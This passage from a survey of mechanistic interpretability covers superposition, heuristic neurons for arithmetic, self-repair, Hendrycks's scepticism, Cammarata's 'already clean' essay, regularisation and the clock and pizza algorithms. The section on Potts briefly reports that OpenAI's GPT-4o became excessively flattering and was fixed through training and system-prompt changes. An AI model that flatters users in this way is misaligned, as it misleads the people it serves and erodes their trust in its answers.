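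Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the mixing and changed the training penalty from the square of each error to its fourth power, which gives large errors more weight. The network still computed only half of the 100 functions under the squared penalty, but it computed all of them about equally well under the new one. Each input activates five to seven neurons, and each neuron is activated by 10 to 12 inputs. When they moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the network's strongest output switched to the one for the second input in every case they tried.

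Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could also explain how it worked. Given the list of neuron sets, they needed only three numbers to describe a network whose loss was 1.13 times the original's, while ignoring half the functions gave a loss about 28 times as high. A list of sets they designed themselves did as well as the learned one. So superposition does not rule out a short explanation. But they knew all 100 features in advance because they had generated the data, and nobody has a list of the features in a language model.

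Nobody can infer this kind of computation from a count of neurons and features either. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that several mechanisms are possible when a layer has far fewer neurons than features. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites some more specific evidence from large language models. Experiments that slightly disturbed the activations suggested that the models correct errors in particular features, a step that some of the theoretical designs need.

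### Arithmetic by many small rules

Superposition might hide a tidy algorithm, but there may also be no single algorithm to find. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for one in four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, none specially trained in arithmetic. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number is a single token, and kept only those the model answered correctly.

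Activation patching showed that a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, where MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 3, this circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. About 200 neurons in each of those MLP layers, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high.

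Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. One neuron activates strongly for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when, for example, the first number is even or falls within a certain range. The neurons' effects add up, and no single neuron determines the answer. Suppose a second neuron raises the logits of numbers between 140 and 165, and a third raises those of numbers ending in 8. Then 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68, is the only number whose logit all three raise.

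Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic test matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy more on prompts that fitted the rule than on others. Accuracy fell by only 29 points on average, from 95%, partly because other rules still favoured the right answer. Switching off neurons from all the rules that fitted a given prompt did much more damage. In one model, switching off 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. Prompts that the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. However, the matching neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support on the prompts it got wrong.

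In the network for addition modulo 113, by contrast, most neurons follow one formula at a handful of frequencies, so a researcher who understands one of them nearly understands the rest. *Assign and Add* (2026) found the same wave pattern in another small model. In Llama 3, a researcher who finds a neuron for results between 150 and 180 learns nothing about what its neighbours do, and roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to that operation. A full account would have several thousand entries, and even if each were clear, nobody could follow it from input to output.

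People may see rules in neurons because they are looking for them, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are human ones. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) avoids part of this problem in a related task. It defines the possible rules from the task itself, before looking inside any model, and then tests which best predict the model's behaviour.

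Other researchers have found more order in the same kind of arithmetic. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that several language models represent numbers on a helix, a spiral that combines circles with a straight line, and add them by a method similar to the modular network's. At some layers, a nine-parameter formula fitted the activations better than a 27-dimensional general-purpose summary. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama also uses its ordinary base-10 addition for cyclic quantities such as months and weekdays. Only a few neurons are responsible, and they fall into groups whose members follow waves of the same period.

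The two accounts may describe the same neurons, since a neuron that responds to results ending in 8 is also following a wave that peaks every ten numbers. Thousands of rules could then reduce to a few waves, much as in the small network. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats addition in language models as sound circuitry even though many mechanisms interact to produce it. Nikankin and colleagues had considered earlier evidence of waves but regarded them as only one part of the mechanism. The answer may also vary between models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that models can learn to add single-token numbers in several ways, and that the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, affects which representation they learn. The bag of heuristics therefore describes individual neurons well, but it doesn't rule out a shorter description.

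### Parts that compensate for each other

The backup heads in GPT-2 small are an example of self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for an ablated one. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced part of this case to heads that normally respond to the output of the name-copying heads. Self-repair also occurs in other tasks. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied it in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing 1,209 factual statements.

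"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a language model with values from other prompts, then measured how much each later layer raised or lowered the logit of the model's preferred answer. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which often lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a layer that directly adds 1.0 to the logit would therefore reduce the logit by only about 0.3, making the layer's direct contribution look smaller than it is. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause of this compensation.

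Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Some of this self-repair is a side effect of ablation. Before a transformer computes its logits, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything left. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers, though they treated the figure as a rough guide. They traced another part of self-repair to small groups of neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and do so less once the head is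 gone. These neurons differ between prompts. For one head, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think that it does have one. They worked with four language models that had to judge whether statements were true, and located the one or two neurons in each that did most to separate true statements from false ones. Instead of simply switching these neurons off, they varied the strength of their signal, $\lambda$, from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed). The contribution of a later part then followed a straight line:

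$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

If the slope $\gamma$ is negative, the part counteracts the signal whenever the signal is present. For example, a part with an own contribution of 0.1 and a $\gamma$ of −0.5 normally contributes 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. When the signal disappears, the part contributes 0.1. This increase of 0.5 looks like compensation for the lost signal, but the part has only stopped counteracting it. Of the 81 later parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The fitted lines also predicted the effect of intermediate strengths that Ahmad and colleagues had left out of the fit, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

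This result is much tidier than Rushing and Nanda's, but it comes from a narrower test. Ahmad and colleagues selected parts whose weights were linked to words for truth and falsehood and used matched pairs of prompts, so the result doesn't explain the variation across ordinary text.

Self-repair makes single ablations misleading, and it adds parts that a complete account must include. But it is weaker evidence than superposition for the view that networks resist explanation. Rushing and Nanda point out that circuit research mostly needs to know whether a part matters, and incomplete compensation usually leaves enough of an effect to detect. If Ahmad and colleagues are right about the counterweights, researchers can also describe each one in a single line.

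### Hendrycks's argument from complexity

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that large neural networks are hard to explain because they are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts influence each other through weak, nonlinear connections. In his view, the difficulty does not depend on any particular mechanism. Scientists seldom explain such systems from the bottom up, and meteorologists, for example, don't track individual molecules.

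Hendrycks also argues that advanced models are too large to reduce to an explanation a person can keep in mind. Such an explanation is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, while the model's weights fill terabytes, so the explanation would have to be at least a billion times smaller than the model. If that were possible, he argues, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. A summary that keeps only the main patterns would leave out the unusual cases, which are often where the risks are.

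Hendrycks supports this with the record of earlier methods:

- Feature visualisations, which are artificial images that strongly activate a neuron, often look too strange to interpret.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter to a decision, but some hardly changed when researchers randomised layers of the model.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences.
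- A study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, took months to find a circuit that worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.
- SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent, and Google DeepMind made them a lower priority in March 2025.

He would rather start from patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can use to detect and change a model's behaviour without tracing circuits.

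### Does complexity rule out simple parts?

The record gives reason to expect slow progress, but it can't show that success is impossible. Saliency maps were never meant to describe a mechanism, so their failure has little bearing on circuits. The BERT and Chinchilla results, which came from researchers testing their own claims on new inputs, do count against particular explanations, but other explanations might pass such tests. The list also omits successes such as the modular addition network, which was already well known when Hendrycks wrote. That network performs only one artificial task, though, so it is a small exception.

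In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) of Stanford University answers the claim that neural networks are impossible to explain by observing that they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Potts argues that they should therefore be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on explaining. Researchers can record every neuron in a network, repeat a run exactly and change one number at a time, but easy experiments do not guarantee short explanations. A computer simulation of a gas offers the same access to every molecule, yet the only short description of the gas is still in terms of quantities such as temperature and pressure. Biology is also a mixed precedent, because biologists have explained many separate mechanisms without arriving at a short account of a whole organism.

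Potts concedes more on safety than on feasibility. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, circuit analysis played no part. This example concerns how useful the research has been so far, and a model could still have clean circuits that nobody has put to use.

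A more basic weakness of Hendrycks's comparison of sizes is that it concerns a whole model, while a circuit explains one behaviour. A paragraph can explain how to look up a number in a telephone directory, even though it couldn't summarise the directory's contents. Much of a language model's size may come from stored facts about the world, and an account of how the model retrieves them need not list them. The network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons is a small example, since three numbers describe its method and the exact contents of its table of neuron sets hardly matter.

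Hendrycks is right that a short explanation implies that a smaller model could do the same job. For modular addition, a few lines of code could replace 230,000 weights. But training still produced a large network with the simple method inside it, so a model's size is a poor guide to whether its parts are simple.

His point about unusual cases is harder to answer. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue between researchers, a sceptical participant estimates that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would reduce it to GPT-3.5's level. Most of that performance comes from abilities that weaker models share, such as basic grammar, so an explanation could score well and still miss everything that makes the stronger model worth studying. The participants also suggest that replacing the induction heads with a strict copying rule would recover perhaps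 10 to 20% of what the heads contribute.

A defender of the field replies that ablations may cause some of the missing performance by pushing a model into states it never normally enters. But the defender also expects models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in complicated ways. If so, a researcher could describe every part correctly and still fail to predict what the model does with an unusual input.

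## The view that networks are legible and the tools misread them

Nick Cammarata helped persuade researchers that neural networks are tangled, but he changed his mind in October 2026. He had studied the neurons of the image model InceptionV1 at OpenAI, and he now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field's best-known examples of superposition were mistakes. He thinks poor tools made orderly neurons look incoherent, and an outdated network design made some of the deeper layers messy. He calls this view a working hypothesis.

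According to Leiphone (雷峰网, 2026), in *推翻一切！*, a Chinese report on the essay, Cammarata uses "clean" to mean that a network has a coherent structure which people can read directly, without first training a second model to untangle it. He does not claim that every neuron has only one job. A clean explanation of a circuit requires more than this readable structure, because it also has to describe how the parts work together. But if he is right, researchers can build circuits out of neurons and need SAEs much less.

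### Two famous examples, read again

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces and car fronts, is the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. Cammarata now thinks it detects a sharp V shape. Leiphone reports that fox faces, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat also activate it, while round things such as balls and wheels suppress it. The new description covers more than the old one, which gave no reason to expect a response to fireboats.

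"V" is also a loose description. Many photographs contain a V somewhere, and the description must also cover the cat legs in the original list. Its accuracy depends on how often the neuron responds to images without a V and how often it ignores images with one. For example, curves dominated the strongest responses of one curve detector but made up only 55% of the total.

The second example is a circuit that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published in 2020. A car neuron passed its signal to several neurons in the next layer that seemed to detect dogs. The researchers took this to mean that the network was storing "car" as a pattern across the dog neurons, and this became the original example of superposition.

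For such a store to be useful, something later in the network has to read it. Suppose three neurons each respond to a different kind of dog, and all three also respond to cars. A dog activates one of them and a car activates all three. A later neuron that adds up their activity and responds only to totals above 2 would detect cars and ignore dogs. Cammarata reports that no neuron reads the combination in this way. His team used AI agents to trace the circuit and to remove connections to see what changed. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect things that face the camera and look the same on both sides, as dogs and cars often do. Later circuits for dogs and for cars both use that information. Cammarata adds that this was the only circuit of its kind he saw, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second.

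This removes the best-known example of superposition in a real network. It doesn't affect the evidence from toy networks, where Elhage and colleagues knew the features in advance and could see them sharing dimensions. Olah and colleagues had already called their own claims speculative, comparing them to the three claims of Theodor Schwann's cell theory, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

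### How the tools misled

Researchers had relied on feature visualisation to see what a neuron detects. The method starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the neuron's activation slightly each time. The final image should show what the neuron responds to most. But it can also include details that raise the activation yet have little to do with the neuron's main role.

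In InceptionV1 those details were often parts of dogs. More than 100 of the about 1,000 categories in its training data, ImageNet, are dog breeds, so the network has many neurons for fur, snouts and ears. Adding a little fur to an image is an easy way to raise the activation of other neurons connected to them. Once the image starts to look like a dog, further changes that raise the activation tend to make it look more like one. The images generated for a neuron that responds to things facing the camera could therefore show dogs. Cammarata's team changed the method's settings so that the generated images activated the network more as real photographs do. They also looked at what suppressed each neuron, as a second check on its role.

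In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe neurons in the language model GPT-2, then tested whether the descriptions predicted the neurons' activity. By the most generous measure, it explained about 1.7% of the neurons. The same year, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small one-layer language model by hand for interpretability, and the median score was 0 out of 14.

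Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that responds to mentions of the Titanic and also seems to have several unrelated functions. In many of those other cases, it is detecting that the next word will be "boat". The labelling tool missed this because it examined only the preceding text, which might be "we missed the last" in one passage and "the fisherman painted his" in another. Nothing in those phrases shows what they have in common.

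Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, independently found a similar case. A neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 adds "John" to the output for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

These examples show that the early scores were too low, but they don't show by how much. Cammarata now estimates that around 90% of the neurons' responses in one modern language model have a single main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. He warns that the number depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For example, the John neuron has one job if researchers judge it by its output, but two if they judge it by its inputs.

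### Recursive generalisation

Even when the tools work properly, some neurons respond to a strange mixture of things. Cammarata attributes most of these mixtures to a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that has learned to detect one thing starts to detect something related, and then something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", which contains them, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

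Under recursive generalisation, each of a neuron's responses is linked to another, so a researcher who finds the links can understand the neuron. Superposition, by contrast, would combine features that need not have anything in common, and a researcher who knew one thing the neuron responds to could infer almost nothing about the rest.

These explanations are risky because people are good at finding links. Leiphone describes a chain that runs from rapeseed flowers to yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers and finally broccoli. A chain with that many steps could probably connect almost any two objects. A better test is to watch the neuron during training. If "diy" appears after "iy" and before "do it yourself", the order supports the explanation, because a chain invented afterwards may not match the order of learning. Cammarata says he has now watched neurons grow in this way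 and has found the pattern everywhere he has looked. Measuring how often equally plausible chains connect randomly chosen responses would show how strongly such links support an explanation.

Even a well-supported chain makes a circuit harder to describe, because when two connected neurons each have several meanings, the connection between them still stands for many relationships. Those relationships may make more sense than they would under superposition, but a person tracing the circuit has to work out which of them matters on a given input.

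### Retraining InceptionV1

The researchers who first studied InceptionV1 found almost no neurons they could interpret in its last layer. Cammarata made what he calls ordinary improvements to the design, without changing the model's size or training data. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the new last layer are easy to interpret.

*AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (DeepTech, 2026) identifies the improved network as a ConvNeXt, a more recent design with residual connections. These let each layer add its result to its input, as in a transformer. InceptionV1 has none, so each layer has to pass on everything later layers will need as well as compute something new. Cammarata says the late layers "overflow". Engineers introduced residual connections to help deep networks learn, and he thinks better legibility was an accidental benefit.

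If so, the result counts against the idea that training favours tangled solutions because they are more accurate, since the design that learns better here is also easier to read. However, ConvNeXt differs from InceptionV1 in several other ways, including how it rescales activations and the function each neuron applies. The comparison therefore supports the claim that architecture matters but doesn't show which part of it is responsible.

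The tools also changed between the two measurements. The early researchers judged the old network with the old visualisations, and Cammarata judged the new network with better visualisations. A fair comparison would apply the new tools to both networks. Leiphone reports that the new tools make far more of the original InceptionV1 interpretable, but gives no figure. Cammarata still found messy deep layers when he retrained the original design, so better tools can't account for the whole improvement. When he followed the least legible neurons in those layers, he found them growing into neighbouring concepts, which he takes as further evidence for recursive generalisation.

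The figure of 99 to 100% also depends on who decides that a neuron is easy to interpret. In the essay's summary, Cammarata gives the figure without a scoring rule and describes the network as the first substantial one he feels he mostly understands. Readers can browse its neurons online and judge for themselves. DeepTech describes a more demanding method that his team used for neurons in language models. One AI agent writes a description of a neuron. A second agent, which has no access to the neuron, uses the description to write new texts that should activate it and similar texts that should not. The test began with 200 randomly chosen neurons. Among the descriptions the team could evaluate, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the texts meant not to. A vague description would fail this test but might satisfy a person browsing images.

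Two other experiments varied the network's capacity. In one, Cammarata trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. One neuron in a small model might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger model had separate neurons for particular kinds. He sees this as evidence against superposition, under which single neurons should respond to unrelated things when neurons are scarce.

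The last layer of a large image classifier is a weak test of scarcity, though. InceptionV1 has 1,024 neurons in that layer and only about 1,000 categories, so each category could almost have its own neuron. The smaller models in the range are a better test of the claim.

He created a much greater shortage in an earlier layer, which contains the curve detectors, by cutting it from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. The ten neurons became more general, but none responded to a mixture of unrelated things. One responded to curves and loops of all kinds, replacing the ten separate curve detectors, and two others responded to round shapes.

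This looks like a direct refutation, but superposition would probably not have worked in that layer anyway. One of the original curve detectors was active at about 11% of image positions. If all 480 neurons were like it, about 53 would be active at once. By the formula in the previous section, storing their features in ten dimensions would create noise of

$$\sqrt{\frac{53}{10}} \approx 2.3$$

when the signal itself has size 1. The network could not have separated the features, and merging similar ones was a better use of ten neurons. Superposition needs rare features, and a language model has far more of those, such as the names of minor towns. The experiment shows that a shortage of neurons doesn't always lead to superposition, which Elhage and colleagues had also found in their toy networks.

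### Can an SAE create a tangle?

If neurons are readable, the features that SAEs find need another explanation. Cammarata suspects that many of them are products of the method. An SAE's training objective does not measure how the network uses its neurons.

An SAE's training goal can produce misleading features. Suppose a layer has one neuron for red things and one for round things, and many objects are both. An SAE can describe a red ball with two items, each with an activation of 1, so the total activity is 2. It can also learn a third item for "red and round", whose direction lies halfway between the two neurons. That item can describe the ball by itself with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so a penalty on total activity favours it. The SAE then lists three features in a two-dimensional space, and each neuron contributes to two of them. A researcher could easily take this for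 superposition, even though the network has one neuron for each property.

The length of the list isn't evidence either, because the researcher chooses the number of features before training the SAE. Leiphone reports that in Cammarata's own comparison, SAE features responded to several times as broad a range of inputs as the original neurons did, whereas an untangling method should make that range narrower.

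Learned features have also led researchers to structures that look real, such as previously missed curve detectors in InceptionV1 and the line-break mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the line-break mechanism by intervening on the model. Researchers can therefore use an SAE to form hypotheses, but they have to test them on the network before concluding that it is tangled.

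### Disorder that the tools did not cause

Some networks are disorganised even when researchers can observe their neurons directly. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compared two kinds of small network that each produce a single picture. Each network takes the position of a point and returns its colour, so a researcher can see everything a neuron does by plotting its activation at every point as an image. The researcher doesn't have to search for inputs that activate the neuron or rely on a labelling tool that could miss something.

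One kind of network came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other from ordinary training by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Both produced the same pictures, but the trained networks were far more disorganised inside. The study's term for this is "fractured entangled representation", which the evolved networks largely avoided.

This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce disorder by itself, but it is less clear whether large models share the problem. Cammarata attributes orderly neurons to networks learning to generalise, and a network that learns one picture never has to deal with a new one, so it gains little from grouping similar things together. His InceptionV1 results also include layers that remained messy when examined with better tools. Both studies therefore indicate that disorder can be real, but they differ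 on how much of it to expect in well-designed models with plenty of data.

### The reception

The essay also drew attention outside the field. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was among those who praised it, according to Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, and an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. Goodfire benefits financially if customers believe that models are readable, but Cammarata is also retracting conclusions that he helped to make famous.

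Other interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic, and MIT Technology Review collected several of their reactions in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Although Christopher Potts had earlier defended interpretability against the claim that networks are impossible to explain, he said that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center estimated that under 0.01% of what happens inside the best models is understood, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

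Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because Cammarata is counting neurons whose role someone can describe. Those descriptions explain little of how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer. Cammarata accepted part of the criticism. He said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

In a later reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) objects that larger models need more neurons for each token, even though these are a smaller share of the total. In another, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) returns to one of the original hopes for circuit research, anticipating harmful behaviour before anyone sees it. Descriptions based on how neurons respond to familiar text may be of limited help in doing this, because the troubling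 cases are the unfamiliar ones.

Linda Linsefors takes a position between the two camps in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026). She expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One of her reasons is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefits. Another is that the residual stream has a greater need for compression, since it is narrower than the MLP layers and shared by all of them. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about the neurons even though the signals that pass between them overlap. A researcher who could read every neuron would then still have to disentangle those signals to trace a circuit.

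## How regularisation makes circuits simpler or more redundant

Cammarata's redesigned InceptionV1 became easier to read without any change in its size or training data. The training procedure could also affect how easy a network is to read, because many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, and regularisation affects which one training reaches. Depending on its type, regularisation can produce a circuit with few parts or one with many parts that do the same job.

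### Three penalties on weights

Suppose two neurons carry the same signal and a later part of the network uses it at full strength. The later part can read one neuron through a connection of weight 1, or both through connections of weight 0.5. Both options give the same result, but how much each adds to the training loss depends on the form of the regularisation penalty.

| Penalty | One connection (1) | Two connections (0.5, 0.5) | One connection after a rotation (0.71, 0.71) |
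|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nonzero weights | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of sizes (L1) | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Sum of squares (L2) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Weight decay works much like a penalty on the sum of squared weights, so when two neurons carry the same signal, it favours two weaker connections over one strong one. With ten copies of the signal, ten connections of weight 0.1 would have a total penalty of 0.1, compared with 1 for a single connection of weight 1, and a researcher tracing the circuit would find ten small contributions instead of one large one. A penalty on the number of nonzero weights favours the single connection. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights is the same either way when the copies are equally strong, but if one of two neurons carries the signal slightly more strongly, reading that neuron alone gives the lowest penalty, whereas the sum of squares is still lower when both are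 read.

This calculation assumes that the copies already exist, but the weights needed to create them also add to the weight decay penalty. For a single ReLU neuron with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1, the squared weights add up to 1² + 1² = 2. Two neurons can each pass on half the signal with weights of 0.71, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5, and their four squared weights also add up to 2. The penalty is the same with or without this kind of duplication, so copies that arise by chance can survive.

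The last column of the table concerns whether features line up with neurons. Suppose a layer stores a feature in its first coordinate, and a later part of the network reads it with weights of 1 and 0. Rotating the layer's coordinates by 45° spreads the feature equally over two coordinates, so reading the same value now takes weights of 0.71 and 0.71. The sum of the squared weights stays at 1, because rotation doesn't change a vector's length, but the other two penalties increase.

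Weight decay therefore does not favour storing one feature per coordinate. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) used this argument to predict that weight decay would hardly affect how far a network divides into separate modules, while a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values would increase the division. The argument applies best to the residual stream, where rotating the activations and adjusting the weights to match leaves the model's behaviour almost unchanged. It is weaker for neurons, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU to its own input, so rotating a layer of neurons changes the computation. Features may line up with neurons because that improves the computation, whatever the penalty.

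### Weight decay and modular addition

One of the cleanest known circuits depends on weight decay, even though this reasoning suggests that weight decay makes circuits harder to follow. When Nanda and colleagues trained their network for addition modulo 113 without weight decay, it memorised the training questions and never formed the trigonometric circuit. With weaker weight decay, the network took longer to generalise. *Omnigrok* (2022) predicts that this time is inversely proportional to the strength of the weight decay, but its experiments followed this rule only roughly. Networks with very weak weight decay generalised sooner than predicted, and very strong weight decay disrupted training.

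Nanda and colleagues followed the change by running two tests throughout training. In one, they kept only the five frequencies that the finished circuit uses, to see how well the unfinished circuit worked by itself. In the other, they removed those frequencies and checked the training questions, to see how far the network still relied on memory. Training had three phases:

1. Memorisation lasted for the first 1,400 passes through the training data. The network learned the training answers without using the five frequencies.
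2. Circuit formation lasted until about pass 9,400. The network still failed on unseen questions, but removing the five frequencies did more and more damage to its answers on the training questions. The sum of squared weights fell steadily.
3. Cleanup lasted until about pass 14,000. The memorised answers disappeared, the sum of squares dropped sharply and the network suddenly succeeded on unseen questions.

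The circuit was largely in place before the test scores gave any sign of it.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) argues that weight decay strengthens the general method because it achieves the same result with smaller weights. Memorising takes more weight for every extra training example, while the trigonometric method takes the same amount however many there are. Nanda and colleagues' results with other moduli fit this. At modulus 53, training on 30% of the questions gave the networks only 843 examples, and they never generalised with the usual weight decay of 1 but did with a weight decay of 5. At modulus 401, 30% gave them about 48,000 examples, and they learned the general method immediately at all six weight decay strengths tested. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* suggests the same principle applies to induction heads. In an earlier experiment, models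 without weight decay first learned to copy from the text and later replaced copying with memorised answers, while models with weight decay kept copying.

Even the modular addition circuit spreads its computation over many neurons, as one would expect from a penalty on the sum of squared weights. It uses 44 neurons for frequency 14 alone, and the 433 neurons that follow a simple formula average almost 87 per frequency. The circuit is still clean, despite having hundreds of parts, because a few formulas describe them all.

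### Why each neuron uses one frequency

Regularisation's penalty on memorising explains why the network abandons memorisation, but not why it adopts waves. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that waves give the largest possible margin when the total size of the weights is fixed. The margin is the smallest gap, across all questions, between the logit of the right answer and the highest logit of a wrong one. The total size has to be fixed because larger weights widen the gap. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap, while regularisation keeps the weights small. When regularisation is very weak, the best compromise is the network with the largest margin for the total size of its weights.

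Morwani and colleagues studied networks with a single hidden layer whose neurons square their input. Squaring lets a neuron multiply, because $(x+y)^2$ contains the term $2xy$. They found that a neuron's contribution to the average margin depends on how strongly each frequency $k$ appears in its weights for the first number ($u_k$), the second number ($v_k$) and the answer ($w_k$). With the waves suitably aligned,

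$$\text{contribution} \propto \sum_k u_k v_k w_k$$

Suppose the squared strengths in each of the three sets add up to 1. A neuron that uses one frequency contributes 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If it divides its weights equally between two frequencies, each strength is 0.71 and each product is 0.35, for a total of 0.71. The sum of squares therefore favours concentrating the weights on one frequency, because the strengths are multiplied, whereas it favoured spreading them in the example with two connections, where the signals were added.

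In a network with the largest possible margin, every neuron therefore uses exactly one frequency. Morwani and colleagues trained networks of this kind and found that almost all of each neuron's input weights were concentrated in a single frequency. In networks with ReLU neurons and an ordinary sum-of-squares penalty, the share was usually about 90%.

The proof applies only to networks trained on every possible pair of numbers, with at least 448 neurons for modulus 113 and an unusual penalty based on the cube of the length of each neuron's weight vector. It identifies the best network but doesn't show that training will reach it. The proof also requires every frequency to be present, 56 for modulus 113, whereas Nanda and colleagues' networks with weight decay used between two and five. The theory therefore accounts for why neurons specialise, but not for the small number of frequencies that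 makes the circuit easy to describe.

### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues reported that every network they trained with weight decay used a version of the same algorithm if it generalised. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that this depends on the network's design. They studied addition modulo 59 and called the known algorithm the clock, because it adds angles. Some of their networks used a different one, which they called the pizza:

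1. The network places each number on a circle, as in the clock.
2. It averages the two points. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre.
3. The MLP works out which line the midpoint is on, much like finding which slice of a pizza it falls in, and raises the logit of the matching answer.

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as the angles of the two inputs and $\gamma$ as the angle of a candidate answer, the score is

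$$\left|\cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\right|\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)$$

The clock's score has only the second factor. The first, the distance of the midpoint from the centre, makes the pizza less reliable for some pairs. With modulus 7 and frequency 1, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 6 + 2 all wrap to 1. The clock gives the right answer a score of 1 each time, while the pizza gives it 1.00, 0.62 and 0.22. When two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is so close to the centre that its direction is hard to read.

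Networks get round this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. The pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variance in the logits from each circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

Zhong and colleagues then varied how much the networks could use attention, from equal attention to every position up to normal attention. Networks with little attention used the pizza and those with more used the clock. The change was sharp, and it came at a higher level of attention in wider networks. The clock needs to multiply signals, which attention can do, whereas the pizza needs only absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can produce. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the clock as adding angles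 and the pizza as adding vectors.

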